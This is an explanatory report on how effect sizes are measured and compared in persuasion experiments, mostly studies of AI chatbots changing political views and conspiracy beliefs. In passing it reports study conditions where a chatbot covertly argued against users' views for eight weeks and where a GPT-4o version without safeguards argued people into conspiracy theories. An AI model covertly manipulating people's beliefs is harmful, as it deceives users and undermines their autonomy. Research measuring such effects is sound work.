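# Effect sizes for attitude change, and why persuasion studies are hard to compare

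## What a persuasion experiment measures

A persuasion experiment tests whether a message changes what people think. Researchers give the message to some people, chosen at random, give the others something unrelated, and compare the opinions of the two groups. The difference between the groups is the effect, and an effect size is a number for how large it is. Political scientists and psychologists have long run such experiments on adverts and doorstep conversations. Many newer experiments test conversations with AI chatbots.

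Results from different experiments are hard to compare, largely because researchers report them in different units. Some papers report the average movement on a rating scale. Others report standard deviations (a measure of spread, explained below), the share of people who changed sides, or how often an AI persuader beat a human one. When Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled experiments on the systems behind chatbots in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, they had to calculate a standardized effect size, meaning one that does not depend on the length of the rating scale, from each study's published summary statistics, because none of the studies had reported one. Even results in the same unit can be hard to compare, since the experiments may compare different things or ask different people.

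### The basic design

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each read a statement about UK policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100, which is called an agreement scale. Software then randomly assigned each person a conversation partner. Some talked to an AI system instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement. Others talked to a human persuader, who could be anyone from an ordinary survey worker to a world-champion debater. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations took place by text and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statement again.

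The researchers calculated the treatment effect by subtracting the control group's average agreement from the treatment group's average agreement after the chat. Across the first two studies, the AI groups ended 13.9 points higher than the control groups. The paper, like many others, calls these "percentage points". "Scale points" is a safer name for hundredths of an agreement scale, because "percentage points" can also mean the difference between two shares of people, such as 35% and 50%.

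### Why there has to be a control group

A persuasion experiment needs a control group because ratings change for many reasons besides the message. People think again about a question they have just answered, or guess what the researchers want to hear. Measuring only how far people moved between their first and second ratings would be simpler, but it would count these changes as persuasion.

Ratings can also change for a purely statistical reason, known as regression to the mean. Any single rating is partly noise, so if researchers select people who gave a high rating, they include some who would usually have answered lower. The group's average rating tends to fall the second time, even if nobody tries to persuade them.

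In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used AI conversations to argue people out of conspiracy theories. They kept only participants who rated their belief at 50 or higher out of 100, so average belief could have fallen even without persuasion. In their second study, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, a drop of 14.6 points, among people who had the standard debunking conversation. It also fell by 1.4 points among control participants, who talked to the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. The estimated effect is the difference between these drops, about 13.1 points after a small adjustment for participants' starting beliefs. Subtracting the control group's drop made little difference here, but the researchers needed a control group to know that.

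A control group is most useful when it starts from the same place as the treated group. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below five. Both kinds of argument push ratings towards the middle, as would regression to the mean. The high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on average, while ratings of scenarios paired with a neutral chat hardly changed, from 5.58 to 5.55. But the neutral ratings began near the middle, so they are weak evidence of how ratings around 7.5 would have changed without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. A comparison with ratings that also began around 7.5, but that the chatbot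 didn't try to change, would have been more direct.

Researchers normally assign participants to groups at random. This makes the groups alike on average, both in traits that researchers measure and in traits they never thought of, although small groups can still differ by chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 participants to three groups to test the effect of telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. Before anyone had chatted, the groups' average attitudes were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3, differences small enough to arise by chance alone.

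The control group usually gets a conversation of its own, so that the two groups differ only in the persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tested how chatbots influence views on policy proposals, had control participants chat about travel. Half of its twelve topics concerned AI chatbots themselves, and simply using one might change a person's mind about them. (Other choices of control can give other effects.)

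The effect in a persuasion experiment is a difference between groups, not one person's before-and-after change. Suppose a woman rates a statement 40, talks to a chatbot and then rates it 60. Without the chat she might have said 40 again, or 55. Researchers can't find out which, because she can't both have the chat and not have it. They use a control group to estimate what people would have said without the chat, but only on average. An effect of 10 scale points could mean that the chat moved everybody by 10, or that it moved one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all.

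*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a set of three experiments with about 77,000 participants, defines the effect as the difference in average opinion after treatment, but still uses the first ratings to estimate that difference more precisely. People who start high mostly end high, so the first ratings predict a good part of the spread in final answers, and removing that part leaves less noise.

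Researchers should compare the groups directly, rather than test each group against its own starting point and then compare the results of those tests. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used and can be highly misleading*, describe a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream in which wrinkles improved significantly among users of the cream but not among users of a placebo. ("Significantly" here means that the change passed a test that chance alone would pass only one time in twenty.) The press took this as proof that the cream worked, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. Bland and Altman then simulated 10,000 trials in which both groups improved by the same amount. In 37% of them, one group's change was significant and the other's was not. Comparing the groups directly produced a false positive in fewer than 5%.

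### How large, and how certain

Nearly every results section uses the terms average, standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far individual answers typically are from their average. If five people answer 10, 30, 40, 50 and 70, the average is 40 and the distances from it are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30. Squaring the distances, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives an SD of 20. (With a sample, researchers usually divide the sum of the squares by the number of people minus one, which makes little difference in large groups.) If answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average.

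From here on, this report uses an invented experiment as its example. On a 0–100 agreement scale, the control group averages 40 after a neutral chat and the treated group averages 50 after a persuasive one. Both groups have an SD of 25, and the answers are roughly bell-shaped. The SD is realistic, since the first ratings in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had SDs from 25.4 to 26.0.

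How much trust the 10-point difference deserves depends on how many people took part. The standard error of an average is the typical amount by which it would miss the true value if researchers repeated the study with new people. It equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of people. With 400 people in each group, that is 25 / 20 = 1.25 points for each average. The difference between two averages carries the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is larger:

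√(1.25² + 1.25²) ≈ 1.77 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) either side of the estimate, here from 6.5 to 13.5. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 would contain the true effect. With only 25 people per group, the same 10-point estimate would have an interval from −3.9 to 23.9, which is too wide to tell whether the message worked at all. With 10,000 per group, the interval would be 9.3 to 10.7. The estimate is the same in all three cases, and so is the SD, because recruiting more people does not change how much they differ from one another.

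The SD is easy to confuse with the standard error because papers often print one or the other in brackets after an average. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial for people who pool studies, lists this among the most common data-entry errors. In the running example, the effect is 10 / 25 = 0.40 SD, but dividing by the standard error of 1.25 would inflate it to 8.

Two results from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments show why an estimate means little without its interval. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to, such as their initial opinion, added 0.43 scale points to its effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Among models that had been through their developers' own varied training, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the model was associated with a gain of 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The estimates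 are close, but the personalization result is good evidence of a small effect, while the computing result is consistent with a moderate gain, a moderate loss or no change.

A result can also be statistically significant but tiny. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by 0.034 SD, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.069. The shift was significant on the preregistered one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. Even the upper end of the interval is far below the 0.36 SD shift produced by a single openly persuasive conversation in the same experiment.

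### One result, five numbers

The running example has one difference between two groups. Here are five correct ways to report it, calculated from the example's invented figures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average movement on the scale | 10 scale points |
| Standardized mean difference | 0.40 SD |
| Relative rise over the control average | 25% |
| Extra people above the midpoint of 50 | 15.5 percentage points (from 34.5% to 50%) |
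| Probability of superiority: the chance that a random treated person scores higher than a random control person | 61% |

A press officer would probably choose the 25%, because the 61% sounds barely better than a coin toss. A coin toss is the right benchmark, since 50% would mean no effect.

Published papers also mix these units. Velez and colleagues report the effect of their open conversation as 0.36 SD, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as a 21-percentage-point shift in a hypothetical vote. The vote figure uses only one of their three questions and counts neutral answers as votes against. Costello and colleagues also report their 13.1-point effect as 0.88 SD, and add that 23.1% of treated participants who began above the midpoint ended below it, against 1.5% of controls, a gap of 21.6 percentage points (calculated here). In SDs, the conspiracy conversations look more than twice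 as powerful as the one about basic income, but the percentage-point shifts are about the same. Part of the reason is that the conspiracy believers started at around 80, far above the midpoint.

### Comparison, population and unit

A reported effect depends on which conditions the researchers compared, whom they studied, and which unit they used to express the result. Papers usually give all of this somewhere, but abstracts and news stories often omit some of it.

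The choice of comparison group alone can change a measured effect threefold. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI moved people 13.9 scale points further than a neutral chat did, but only 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Both figures describe how persuasive the AI was, but a reader who compared the 4.6 with another study's effect against a neutral chat would badly underrate the AI.

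The size of an effect also depends on which participants are counted. For the most persuasive AI set-ups in their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 scale points among all participants and 26.1 among those who initially disagreed with the statement. Either could be reported as the headline figure. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the statement supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. The 48% is a share of initial opponents, not of all participants, and it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. The participants in all these experiments were online survey-takers who had agreed to a conversation for pay, and people who would never agree to one may respond differently.

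One paper can report the effect in the running example as "10 pp" and another as "15.5 pp", because the first uses "pp" for hundredths of the scale and the second uses it for percentage points in the share of people. A reader who compared the two numbers directly would think the second message was about one and a half times as persuasive as the first, but both figures describe the same message and the same people.

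## Average movement on an agreement scale

In the running example, the two groups' averages differ by 10 scale points. Statisticians call this a raw mean difference because it stays in the units of the original scale. Researchers make a few choices before they calculate it, starting with how to handle the first ratings.

### Adjusting for the first rating

In many experiments, participants rate their agreement both before and after the message, so researchers can calculate the effect in three ways. They can ignore the first ratings and compare the two groups' final ratings. They can compare how far each group moved on average. Or they can adjust for the first rating by using regression to predict each person's final rating from it, then comparing how far above or below the predictions the two groups ended.

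If the researchers assigned people at random, all three methods estimate the same effect, but some do it more precisely than others. The precision depends on the correlation between first and final ratings, written r. It is 1 if the first ratings predict the final ones perfectly and 0 if they don't help at all. When the ratings are equally spread out both times, comparing movement multiplies the standard error by √(2(1 − r)), and adjusting multiplies it by √(1 − r²). With 400 people in each group of the running example, the 10-point effect would have these standard errors:

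| Correlation between ratings | Final ratings only | Comparing movement | Adjusting for the first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.77 | 2.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

When the correlation is weak, comparing movement is less precise than comparing final ratings, because it adds the noise of a second rating and removes little. Adjusting doesn't have this problem in a large sample. People who rate the same statement twice within half an hour tend to give similar answers, so using the first rating can improve precision a lot. At a correlation of 0.8, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to get the same precision from the final ratings alone.

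Adjusting for starting ratings also corrects for chance differences between randomly assigned groups. Suppose the treated group happened to start 2 points above the control group and finished 10 points above it. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, about 1.6 points of the starting difference should remain without any persuasion, so the adjusted effect is 8.4 points. Comparing movement would subtract the full 2 points, which is slightly too much because part of a chance difference fades by itself.

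### Averaging several questions

Researchers often measure an attitude with several statements, average each person's answers, and compare the groups as before. If a message raises agreement with three statements about basic income by 15, 10 and 5 points, the effect on the average is 10 points.

Some statements are worded against the message's position ("Basic income would make people lazy"), so supporters give them low ratings. Researchers have to subtract these ratings from 100 before averaging. If they forgot to do this for the third statement, its 5-point effect would count as −5, and the average would be 6.7.

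Averaging helps mainly because random noise in the separate answers partly cancels out. If each of the three answers has an SD of 25 and they correlate at 0.5 with one another, their average has an SD of about 20.4. The standard error of the effect then falls from 1.77 to 1.44 points, while the effect stays at 10. But an average can mix questions the message addressed with others it barely touched, which makes a strong effect on one question look like a weak effect on all of them.

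### Putting different scales on the same length

A movement of half a point means one thing on a five-point scale and another on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers can convert every answer to a position between 0 and 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Cohen, Cohen, Aiken and West (1999), in *The Problem of Units and the Circumstance for POMP*, called a score rescaled to run from 0 to 100 "percent of maximum possible". A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 50. For a difference between two groups, the scale's minimum cancels out, so one can divide the difference by the scale's range and multiply by 100.

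A scale's length is the number of gaps between its answers, which is one fewer than the number of answers. One step is therefore 25 scale points on a five-point scale and 16.7 on a seven-point scale. Velez and colleagues' effect of 0.49 on a five-point scale is 12.3 scale points; dividing by five instead of four would wrongly give 9.8.

Rescaling two scales to the same length doesn't make people use them in the same way. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) looked at data from a public website where an AI argues against conspiracy theories. Visitors rated their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, and their answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. The most common pair of answers was 100 before the conversation and 100 after it (9% of visitors), followed by 0 and 0 (6%) and 50 and 50 (3%). The visitors who stayed at 50 may have been unsure both times, or they may have clicked through without touching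 the slider, which started at 50. A five-step question with nothing selected in advance would not record a midpoint answer for someone who skipped it.

The steps between labelled answers may not be equal either. Dollman used the slider's labels to divide it into seven categories of different widths, with "uncertain" from 45 to 55, "uncertain (lean true)" from 55 to 65, "probably true" from 65 to 85 and "definitely true" above 85. Between category midpoints, the three steps up from "uncertain" are 10, 15 and 17.5 points (calculated here). The rescaling formula would make each step 16.7 points. Dollman's boundaries are one person's judgement, but treating the steps as equal is also a judgement, and researchers rarely defend it.

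The ends of a scale can also differ in meaning. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers used ChatGPT to try to talk people out of economic misconceptions. They scored answers from 0 to 4 and gave a 0 to everyone who switched to the consensus view among economists. If the scores are rescaled to 0–100, a person who started at 4 and switched would move 100 points, while on a slider the same person might have moved only from 90 to 40.

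### What "percentage points" can mean

"Percentage points" can refer to stated confidence, as well as to movement in agreement and differences between shares of people. Participants in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* gave their confidence in a theory "on a scale of 0% to 100%", so a fall in their average from 80% to 65% would naturally be called 15 percentage points. The term can also refer to money. If participants may give away part of a £1 bonus, each penny is 1% of it, so a rise of 5 pence in the amount given can appear as "5 percentage points".

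News reports often don't explain when a figure is an average movement on a scale. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes the strongest AI set-up in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments as reaching "15.9 percentage points of persuasion". Many readers would wrongly take this to mean that about 16 people in 100 changed their minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, avoids the problem by describing the average effect from the same experiments as around 10 points on a scale from zero to 100.

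### Absolute and relative change

A bigger source of confusion is the difference between a fall of 20 points and a fall of 20%. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a statement. Participants then rated that statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and the researchers excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. The AI then spent three rounds arguing against the theory or, in the control group, discussing something unrelated. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

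The best-known result is that the conversations reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level. Belief fell by 16.8 scale points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* overstated both effects by reporting a drop of "about 20 percentage points".

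The percentages also make the two experiments look more alike than they were. Belief fell by 21.4% in the first treated group and 19.4% in the second, but the effect in scale points was about a quarter smaller in the second experiment. The two measures differ partly because the percentages leave out the control groups, where belief fell by 1.0% in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second. Subtracting those falls leaves 20.4% and 16.5% (calculated here).

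Costello and colleagues also published standardized effects of 1.15 and 0.79, which depend on the standard deviation they divided by. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4% of controls. The size of the effect also depended on which beliefs were measured. The treated group's belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories fell by only 3.05 points. If the researchers had averaged those 15 with the theory the AI discussed, the conversations would have looked weak.

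The exact figures from 2024 need some caution because *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026, a warning to readers while editors look into a problem. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules described in the paper did not match those in the published analysis, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 they added corrected data to the paper's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses there cover 2,044 believers, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and the researchers still put the reduction at about 20%. The scale-point effects of 16.8 and 12.3 predate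 the correction.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the basic finding came from the data errors. Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, published a trial of 1,224 Americans in which an AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories compared with two control groups. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that conversations with an AI work even when people think they are talking to a human.

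### Why relative change is a poor measure for attitudes

Relative change makes sense for quantities with a real zero, such as money or weight. On an agreement scale, it depends on how the researchers number the scale. In the running example, the 25% rise in agreement is also a 17% fall in disagreement, from 60 to 50. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same averages would be 2.6 and 3.0, a rise of 15%.

Dollman defends relative change for beliefs, where zero at least means "definitely false". He argues that a fall from 40 to 20 is comparable to a fall from 80 to 40 because both halve the belief, and that crossing 50 is not special. But the relative changes are very different when measured as disbelief, which rises by a third in the first case (from 60 to 80) and triples in the second (from 20 to 60).

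There are also two ways to average a relative change. Suppose one person's agreement falls from 100 to 80 and another's from 50 to 30. Their individual falls are 20% and 40%, which average 30%. Dividing their average fall of 20 points by their average starting point of 75 gives 27%.

A later trial shows how much the starting level matters. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, so their average belief began at 55. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued against the theory with some of them and for it with the others. Here are the results of arguing against it, next to those of earlier trials with believers:

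| Trial | Fall in scale points | Relative fall in the treated group | Published standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024), first experiment | 16.8 | 21.4% | 1.15 |
| Costello and colleagues (2024), second experiment | 12.3 | 19.4% | 0.79 |
| *Just the Facts* (2026), second study | 13.1 | 18.1% (calculated here) | 0.88 |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), first study | 12.1 (no control group) | 22% | 1.06 |

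The trial with the smallest fall in scale points has the largest relative fall, because its participants started much lower. Which conversation appears to have worked best therefore depends on whether the change is reported in points or as a percentage.

Costello and colleagues did not use a control group because control participants in earlier trials had hardly moved. Their design still offers some protection against drift, because they measured the effect of the AI arguing for the theory as well as against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory. Any drift that affected everyone would have inflated one effect and reduced the other by the same amount, so it cancels out in their average of about 12.9 points (calculated here).

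In the same trial, the AI moved people about equally far in both directions on average, but this hid a difference in how many people moved a lot. Of those it argued out of a conspiracy theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Arguments for a conspiracy theory more often produced small shifts. The 7% is therefore more relevant than the 13.6-point average to the worry that AI will create committed believers.

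### Nineteen AI models on one scale

Scale points are useful for comparing persuaders tested in the same way, as many were in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. UK adults each talked to an AI about one of 707 political issues. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have received the same fee for leaving early.

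The 19 models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. The researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence. They also trained some models specifically to persuade.

Across all these conditions, the conversations moved people 9.4 scale points further than the control condition did. Among people who initially disagreed, the average was 15.2 points. These people had more room to move towards agreement, so the higher figure is not evidence that the persuader was better.

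Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and the conversation 3.60 points more. The paper also describes conversation as 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The 52% matches the printed figures, but 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48%, not 41%, so the gain in points is safer to quote.

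A ratio of two effects is more meaningful than a percentage change in a rating. An effect has a real zero, no persuasion, so the ratio doesn't depend on the scale's length or on which end counts as agreement. But a ratio can make a small difference sound large. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, a difference of 2.3 points (10.6 against 8.3). When the effect in the denominator is close to zero, chance alone can make the ratio enormous.

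Using one unit for every effect makes it easy to compare which factors mattered most. Training small and large open models to pick their most persuasive replies added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart. Personalization added 0.43 points, much less than either.

A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the message effect and the added conversation effect total about 9 points, 3.3 to 3.8 points remained (calculated here).

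### The case for raw units and its limits

Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, argued that researchers should usually report effects in the original units. A standardized effect changes when participants are more alike than usual or when the question measures their attitudes less reliably, even if the message moves everyone just as far. A raw effect is less sensitive to both. Readers can also judge whether a raw effect matters by looking at the question and comparing the two ratings.

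The objection to this measure is that a scale point has no fixed meaning outside its own question. Ten points of agreement with "The government should consider raising fuel duty" are not the same as 10 points with "The government should double fuel duty". Moderate supporters of a higher tax could give the first statement 90, which leaves little room for an increase, and the second 30. The endpoints also differ between studies. In the conspiracy trials, 100 meant that a claim was definitely true, while in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments it meant full agreement with a political opinion.

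This objection matters little for comparisons within one experiment. If two AI models argue for the same statements with similar people, and one moves them 3.5 points further, that model was more persuasive in that setting, however much change in attitude a point represents. The objection is much more serious for comparisons between experiments. One AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12.3 points on a 0–100 scale, and others raised agreement with political opinions by 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale. Both effects are real, but we can't tell from the 2.9-point difference whether the first AI was more persuasive.

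## Effects in standard deviation units

Researchers standardize an effect by dividing it by a standard deviation (SD), so the running example's 10 scale points become 0.40 SD. On a seven-point scale, the same pattern of answers would give a difference of 0.6 steps and an SD of 1.5 steps, and the effect would still be 0.40 SD.

Dividing by an SD therefore removes the effect of scale length, but the result still depends on which SD researchers use. They can choose from at least five, and in the running example the choice can more than double the result.

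### Cohen's d, Glass's delta and Hedges' g

The most common version is Cohen's d, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Its divisor is the pooled SD, which combines the spread of the two groups and gives more weight to the larger one:

d = (treated average − control average) / pooled SD

pooled SD = √[((n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 400 people in each group of the running example, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.26 to 0.54.

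Glass's delta uses the control group's SD alone:

delta = (treated average − control average) / control group's SD

This matters when a message changes how much people disagree as well as what they think on average. Suppose the message in the running example won over some people and annoyed others, raising the treated group's SD to 30. The pooled SD would be 27.6 and d would fall to 0.36, while delta would stay at 0.40. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends delta whenever the two SDs differ substantially.

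Hedges' g corrects a small bias. In small samples, d is on average slightly too far from zero, so researchers multiply it by a number just below 1:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4df − 1))

The degrees of freedom, df, are n₁ + n₂ − 2 for two separate groups. With 10 people in each group, df is 18 and a d of 0.40 becomes a g of 0.38. With 400 in each, the correction lowers the same d by only about 0.0004. Most experiments with AI persuaders have hundreds of participants, so it rarely matters whether a paper reports d or g. The standard deviation that the researchers divided by matters much more, and the label d or g doesn't reliably identify it. As Lakens points out, researchers use the name "Cohen's d" for effect sizes calculated in different ways.

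### Five possible divisors

When people rate a statement before and after the message, researchers have two sets of ratings to take an SD from. They can also use the SD of the changes between them, or the SD of the residuals, meaning the gaps between people's final ratings and what their first ratings predicted. Here is the same 10-point effect with each divisor, assuming that the first and final ratings are equally spread out:

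| Divisor | Effect if ratings correlate at 0.8 | Effect if ratings correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the control group's final ratings | 10 / 25 = 0.40 | 10 / 25 = 0.40 |
| Pooled SD of both groups' final ratings | 10 / 25 = 0.40 | 10 / 25 = 0.40 |
| SD of the first ratings (baseline SD) | 10 / 25 = 0.40 | 10 / 25 = 0.40 |
| SD of the changes | 10 / 15.8 = 0.63 | 10 / 11.2 = 0.89 |
| SD of the residuals | 10 / 15.0 = 0.67 | 10 / 10.9 = 0.92 |

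People's opinions differ a lot from one another, but most people give similar answers twice. The changes are therefore less spread out than the ratings, and dividing by their SD gives a bigger number. Morris and DeShon (2002), in *Combining Effect Size Estimates in Meta-Analysis With Repeated Measures and Independent-Groups Designs*, gave formulas for moving between the two kinds of effect size. If both sets of ratings have the same SD and correlate at r, then:

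d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

The z in d_z stands for the difference between a person's two ratings. Strictly, d_z describes one group measured twice, but researchers who compare changes between a treated group and a control group can also divide by the standard deviation of the changes. When the two ratings correlate at 0.5, d_z equals the effect size calculated with the standard deviation of the ratings themselves. At lower correlations, d_z is smaller.

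Lakens illustrates the difference with invented ratings of two films, which average 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10. If ten people rated one film and ten others rated the second, d is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, d_z is 1.50, although the two cases use the same set of ratings.

The larger number is useful for planning a study, because how easily researchers will detect an effect depends on the correlation. Lakens calculates that a 95% chance of detecting the difference between the films would require 44 people if each rated one film, but only 8 if each rated both. Dunlap and colleagues, whom Lakens cites, objected to reporting d_z as the size of an effect because a high correlation makes an effect easier to detect without making it bigger. Their objection seems right for comparing persuaders, since a chatbot doesn't become more persuasive because people answer the second survey more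 consistently.

The choice of standard deviation can even change which message appears to work better. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016), participants listened to recordings that attacked conspiracy theories with rational arguments or with ridicule. The published effects were 0.13 for rational arguments and 0.11 for ridicule. Dividing the published t statistics by the square root of the number of people gives a d_z of 0.33 for rational arguments and 0.41 for ridicule (calculated here). Ridicule has the larger d_z despite its smaller published effect, so the people who heard it must have changed by more similar amounts than those who heard rational arguments.

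In a more recent trial, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, the choice of SD changes d almost threefold. Belief fell by 7.06 points among people who talked with the chatbot and rose by 0.82 among controls, a difference of 7.88 points. The published d of 0.63 is consistent with dividing this difference by the pooled SD of the changes, about 12.5 points. But the changes had an SD of 16.65 in the treated group and only 5.77 in the control group, because controls mostly repeated their first answer. Dividing by the treated group's SD would give a d of 0.47, and dividing by the control group's would give 1.37 (both calculated here). Glass's reason for preferring the control group's SD makes sense for ratings but not for changes, where that SD mainly reflects how consistently people answer a question.

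Sometimes nobody makes the choice deliberately. When a paper reports no standardized effect, other researchers often calculate one from its t value:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In the running example, comparing final ratings gives a t of about 5.7, which the formula correctly converts to 0.40. If the researchers adjusted for first ratings that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones, t is about 9.4 and the formula gives 0.67, because the researcher doing the conversion has divided by the residual SD, perhaps without knowing it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* calculated its effect sizes from t and F values (F is a related test statistic) as well as means and SDs, so its readers would need to know which analysis each t or F came from.

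For experiments with two ratings and a control group, the baseline SD is a good default unit, since the message can't have affected it. The documentation of metafor, a software package for pooling studies, describes a version of this effect size from Morris (2008) that pools the baseline SDs of both groups. Pooling can make the estimate more precise, but it assumes that the two groups' true baseline SDs are equal, as they should be when researchers assign people at random.

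Velez and colleagues similarly standardized each question in their universal basic income experiment, using the average and SD among people who hadn't received the covert treatment, measured before the final chat. The openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which implies an SD of about 1.36 points (calculated here).

### How selecting participants raises d

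A baseline SD depends on which people the researchers include in the study. Many persuasion experiments include only people who disagree with the message, because the researchers want to know whether it can change their minds.

Suppose the researchers in the running example had admitted only people who rated the statement below 50. About two thirds of people would qualify, based on the control group's average of 40 and SD of 25. Their ratings would average about 26, with an SD of about 17. If the message still moved everyone by 10 points, the published effect would be 10 / 17 = 0.59 SD, almost 50% larger than the 10 / 25 = 0.40 SD without the restriction.

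The effect size here also depends on which SD is used as the divisor. The selected people's ratings spread out again the second time, partly because some of them had given an unusually low answer the first time. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the control group's final ratings would have an SD of about 20, and dividing by that would give an effect size of 0.49.

Differences in recruitment can also make effects hard to compare, even when researchers exclude nobody. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested openly persuasive conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. The effect was 0.56 SD with the AI model DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 SD among the registered voters in the main experiment. Claude probably moved the Prolific participants further than the voters moved, though a narrower spread of opinion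 on Prolific could explain some of the difference. If the Prolific participants had moved only 0.49 points, as the voters did, an effect of 0.82 SD would require an SD of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale (calculated here), and people rarely agree that closely about basic income.

### How noisy questions lower d

Part of the spread in any set of ratings is noise. People misread questions, answer in a hurry or hesitate between 60 and 70. This noise makes the SD larger but leaves the average effect where it was, so d shrinks. Psychologists call the share of the variance (the squared SD) that isn't noise the reliability of a measure, and the relationship is simple:

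observed d = d without noise × √reliability

Averaging several questions cancels some of the noise and raises d. In the following table, each question has an SD of 25, the questions correlate at 0.5 with one another, and the message moves every one of them by 10 points:

| Questions averaged | SD of the average | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 17.7 | 0.57 |

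A researcher could therefore raise d from 0.40 to 0.54 by asking ten questions instead of one, without persuading anyone further. A reader comparing a ten-question study with a one-question study would credit the first study's message with an advantage that came from the questionnaire.

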